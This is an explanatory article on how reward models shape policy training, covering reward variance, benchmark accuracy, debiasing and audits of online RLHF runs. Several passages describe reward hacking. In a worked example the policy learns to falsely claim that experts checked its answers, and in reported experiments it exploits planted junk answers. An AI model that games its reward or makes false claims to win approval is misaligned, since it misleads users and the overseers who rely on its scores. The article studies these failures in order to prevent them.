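"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the judge's scores across the initial policy's responses. An eightfold drop in variance therefore doubles the minimum time. The bound applies to true reward as well as to the judge's score. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even with a judge that ranks every pair correctly, if its scores are close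 together. The paper also shows, in a simplified model of the policy, that training can be fast with a judge that gets nearly every pair wrong, provided it scores one excellent response far above the rest.

To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B online against several judges, using a strong reward model, the gold judge, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five of the judges on different mixtures of responses from the starting policy and other models. For a sixth, they compressed the gold judge's scores without changing their order. They put all the judges' scores on a common scale before measuring variance. The table shows three of the five trained judges, the compressed one and the gold judge.

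| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold judge | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Across the six judges other than the gold one, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 when measured on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations are due largely to the compressed judge, which is perfectly accurate by design, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy does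 not always correlate negatively with progress. They also found that judges trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking when their accuracy was high on other models' responses but low on the policy's own.

Reward variance predicts how fast a policy learns, but not whether it learns the right thing. During the first couple of passes, training on a proxy judge could raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold judge. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could fall. A bias also adds variance. If a judge gives a bonus $b$ to a share $p$ of responses regardless of quality, the variance grows by $b^2p(1-p)$. In a comparison of four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but did not produce a higher gold reward because the model's accuracy was low.

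### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Developers usually choose a judge by its benchmark accuracy. Two studies compared how well that accuracy predicts results for best-of-n sampling and for PPO. Best-of-n resembles offline labelling because the judge only ranks responses from an unchanged policy.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. Each model served in turn as the gold judge, with the others as proxies. They divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing a proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold judge directly. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, which ran without a KL penalty. Proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Flipped labels mostly produce errors without a common direction,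 so accuracy might be an even weaker predictor of this ratio for judges with systematic biases.

Pairs of middling and poor responses best predicted the results for best-of-n. Pairs of top and middling responses were the best predictors for PPO, probably because PPO moves the policy towards responses it rarely wrote at first. An online judge therefore has to tell top responses from middling ones.

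Testing judges on the policy's own responses helped less than the results of Razin and colleagues suggest. It raised the correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64. The difference may come from how the researchers built their judges. Label noise should lower accuracy on responses from any source, while Razin and colleagues varied the source of the training responses.

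*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require the judge to pick the one correct response out of four. Some questions have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well on these, a judge must separate right answers from wrong ones by more than it separates right answers from each other, so strong arbitrary preferences among right answers count against it.

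The benchmark predicted best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 judges. For PPO, Malik and colleagues used 17 judges to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO. Three weak judges, including some deliberately trained on reversed preferences, gave poor results. The others fell into distinct groups:

| Judge | Number of judges | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
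|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, with similar prompts in its training data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The judges built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and gave the best results for best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy through PPO. They started from the same pretrained model as the policy but differed in later training, so even a small difference in lineage can matter. Across these 14 judges, the correlation between benchmark score and result, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.66 for best-of-16 and −0.72 for PPO. The negative correlation reflects the choice of judges and does not mean that accuracy is harmful. Within the first group, a 19-point gap in benchmark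 scores made almost no difference to PPO results.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own model family somewhat higher than other reward models do. Lineage may therefore matter because an unrelated judge pushes the policy towards another model's style, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

The judge's lineage seems to matter less offline. In *Debiasing Reward Models*, a judge based on Gemma and one based on Llama each labelled pairs for DPO. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 26.1% to 37.5% with the Gemma-based judge and to 37.8% with the Llama-based one. Gemma-2-9B-it also improved with both. A judge with 70 billion parameters was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate on a benchmark, but it raised Llama's win rate only to 40.6%. Benchmark accuracy may be an imperfect guide to offline results too.

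### A judge that is 95% accurate

If a judge's errors were pure noise, 95% accuracy would be excellent. Wen and colleagues analyse a judge whose score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. Their equations imply that each extra point of the judge's score brings, on average, this much true quality:

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(A-\tfrac12)\big)$$

where $A$ is the judge's accuracy on random pairs. The result is 0.98 points at 95% accuracy and 0.50 at 75%. The formula no longer holds when the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

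Suppose a dataset contains pairs of answers from other models. A judge picks the better answer in 95% of the pairs, and its errors are random. On average, the judge gives a good answer 3 points and a bad one 0. The policy being trained writes good answers half the time. In 1% of its responses, whether good or bad, it claims that experts have checked the answer. No response in the dataset makes this claim, and the judge gives 8 points to any response that does.

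In theory, offline training at β = 0.5 makes more than 99% of the policy's answers good, and no label encourages the false claim. At the optimum of online training with the same judge and β, responses with the claim have a weight of 0.01 × $e^{16}$, compared with 0.495 × $e^{6}$ for good answers without it. The claim therefore appears in 99.8% of responses, and half the answers are bad, as before training. Doubling β to 1 still leaves the claim in 74% of responses. Online training would also encounter the flaw early, since a batch of 256 responses would contain two or three examples from the start.

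The judge also becomes less accurate as the claim spreads. If a share $p$ of answers contain the claim, the judge's accuracy on pairs of one good and one bad answer is $0.5 + 0.45(1-p)^2$. This assumes that the claim stays equally common in good and bad answers, that the judge always prefers an answer with the claim to one without it, and that it guesses when both answers have the claim.

| Share of the policy's responses with the claim | Judge's accuracy on the policy's pairs | Judge's accuracy on the dataset |
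|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 95% |
| 10% | 86% | 95% |
| 50% | 61% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% |

Testing the judge on the policy's responses before training would therefore reveal almost nothing, unless someone looked at the few responses with the claim.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar case in real judges. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, while the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. In online training on hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted each of two kinds of junk answer on more than 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%. The policy wrote such answers often enough to exploit the judge only because the researchers had planted them.

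### Correcting the judge or the pairs

One way to meet the offline requirement is to remove a bias from the judge before it labels anything. *Debiasing Reward Models* does this without retraining. The researchers ran 500 examples through a reward model and looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type, and words shared with the prompt. When the model scored new responses, they set each of those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to its median activity.

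They applied this to two judges, GRM and FsfairX, and used the labels for one-shot DPO. With GRM, the share of pairs in which the longer answer won fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share won by the answer with more exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%. The preference for bold type hardly changed. With FsfairX, the preferences for all five features stayed about the same, perhaps because the method had altered far fewer of its neurons.

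The table compares the results for Gemma-2-9B-it with those of a simpler correction that subtracts 0.001 points per character from the judge's score. Lengths and bold markers come from answers to MT-Bench questions, and win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of the labels | Average length (characters) | Bold markers per answer | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
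| No DPO | 1,323 | 14.8 | 48.4% | 40.2% |
| GRM | 1,538 | 21.2 | 58.8% | 57.2% |
| GRM, neurons corrected | 1,511 | 20.1 | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| GRM, length penalty | 1,194 | 18.3 | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| FsfairX | 1,612 | 18.6 | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| FsfairX, neurons corrected | 1,611 | 18.4 | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 1,346 | 15.3 | 61.0% | 54.6% |

Correcting GRM's neurons removed only about an eighth of the length that DPO had added, and correcting FsfairX's removed almost none. Length-controlled win rates rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points across the four combinations of judge and policy. However, FsfairX's preference for the five features did not clearly fall, so less biased labels cannot easily explain its gains. Variation between training runs may have contributed.

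The length penalty had a much larger effect and shows the opposite risk, a preference for shorter answers. With the penalty, the longer answer won only 25.7% of GRM's pairs, and DPO made Gemma's answers shorter. The length-controlled win rate improved, but the raw win rate fell by seven points.

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and balance the pairs. If the longer answer wins 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, removing 2,000 of those wins leaves 4,000 on each side. Removing the pairs with the closest scores first may be best, because a small bias changes the winner only when the scores are close. Like the penalty, balancing can remove a legitimate preference for long answers, and it can leave a bias towards some other feature in place.

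Both methods can help online training, but they protect it less than they protect offline training. Singhal and colleagues shortened PPO's answers considerably by balancing the data used to train the reward model. The neuron correction works whenever the judge scores a response, so it could also be used during online training, although the researchers tested it only with DPO. Both corrections are based on existing text, and the policy may later produce responses that get undeserved scores for other reasons.

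### Protecting an online run

Before an online run, a developer needs to audit the judge and the policy together. One way is to measure exposure, which Lyu and colleagues used to predict the first flaw that training would exploit. Their check used 4,000 responses from the policy, about 5% of the number in one training run. One judge accepted each junk pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no run exploited that judge.

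This approach requires a list of suspected flaws. The developer can find other flaws by reading the responses that the judge scores highest. In the example above, a sample of 300 responses has a 95% chance of including the false claim at least once, and the claim's 8 points would put that response near the top. Offline, the developer can search the labelled dataset itself for such cases.

Ensembles of judges also protect the two regimes differently. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time, which improves offline labels. Online, the ensemble also has to withstand a policy that learns from its scores. If one of the three gives an undeserved bonus of 3 points, averaging leaves 1 point, and at β = 0.1 that still multiplies the odds of the flaw by 22,000. Using the lowest of the three scores would remove the bonus. Neither rule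 helps against a bias that all three share, such as a preference for length. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles may also help online because several judges are less likely to give all the policy's responses nearly the same score.

Online training can also retrain the judge on the policy's latest responses and then continue. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, this reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. One-shot offline training has no later responses to label, so correcting the judge means relabelling the dataset and starting again.

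A second judge can monitor either kind of training. In offline training, it can help choose which checkpoint to keep, since the DPO loss does not show when quality starts to fall. In online training, it is a warning sign if the second judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores keep rising. The second judge's scores should not become part of the reward, because the policy would learn to satisfy both judges. The second judge can be much slower and more expensive than the training judge because it scores only a sample of responses. With 256 responses per step, checking 300 responses every 50 steps covers about 2% of the total.

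The second judge will miss a bias it shares with the first. A program that counts words, lists and bold type takes almost no compute and isn't biased toward any of them, but it detects only the features someone thought to count.
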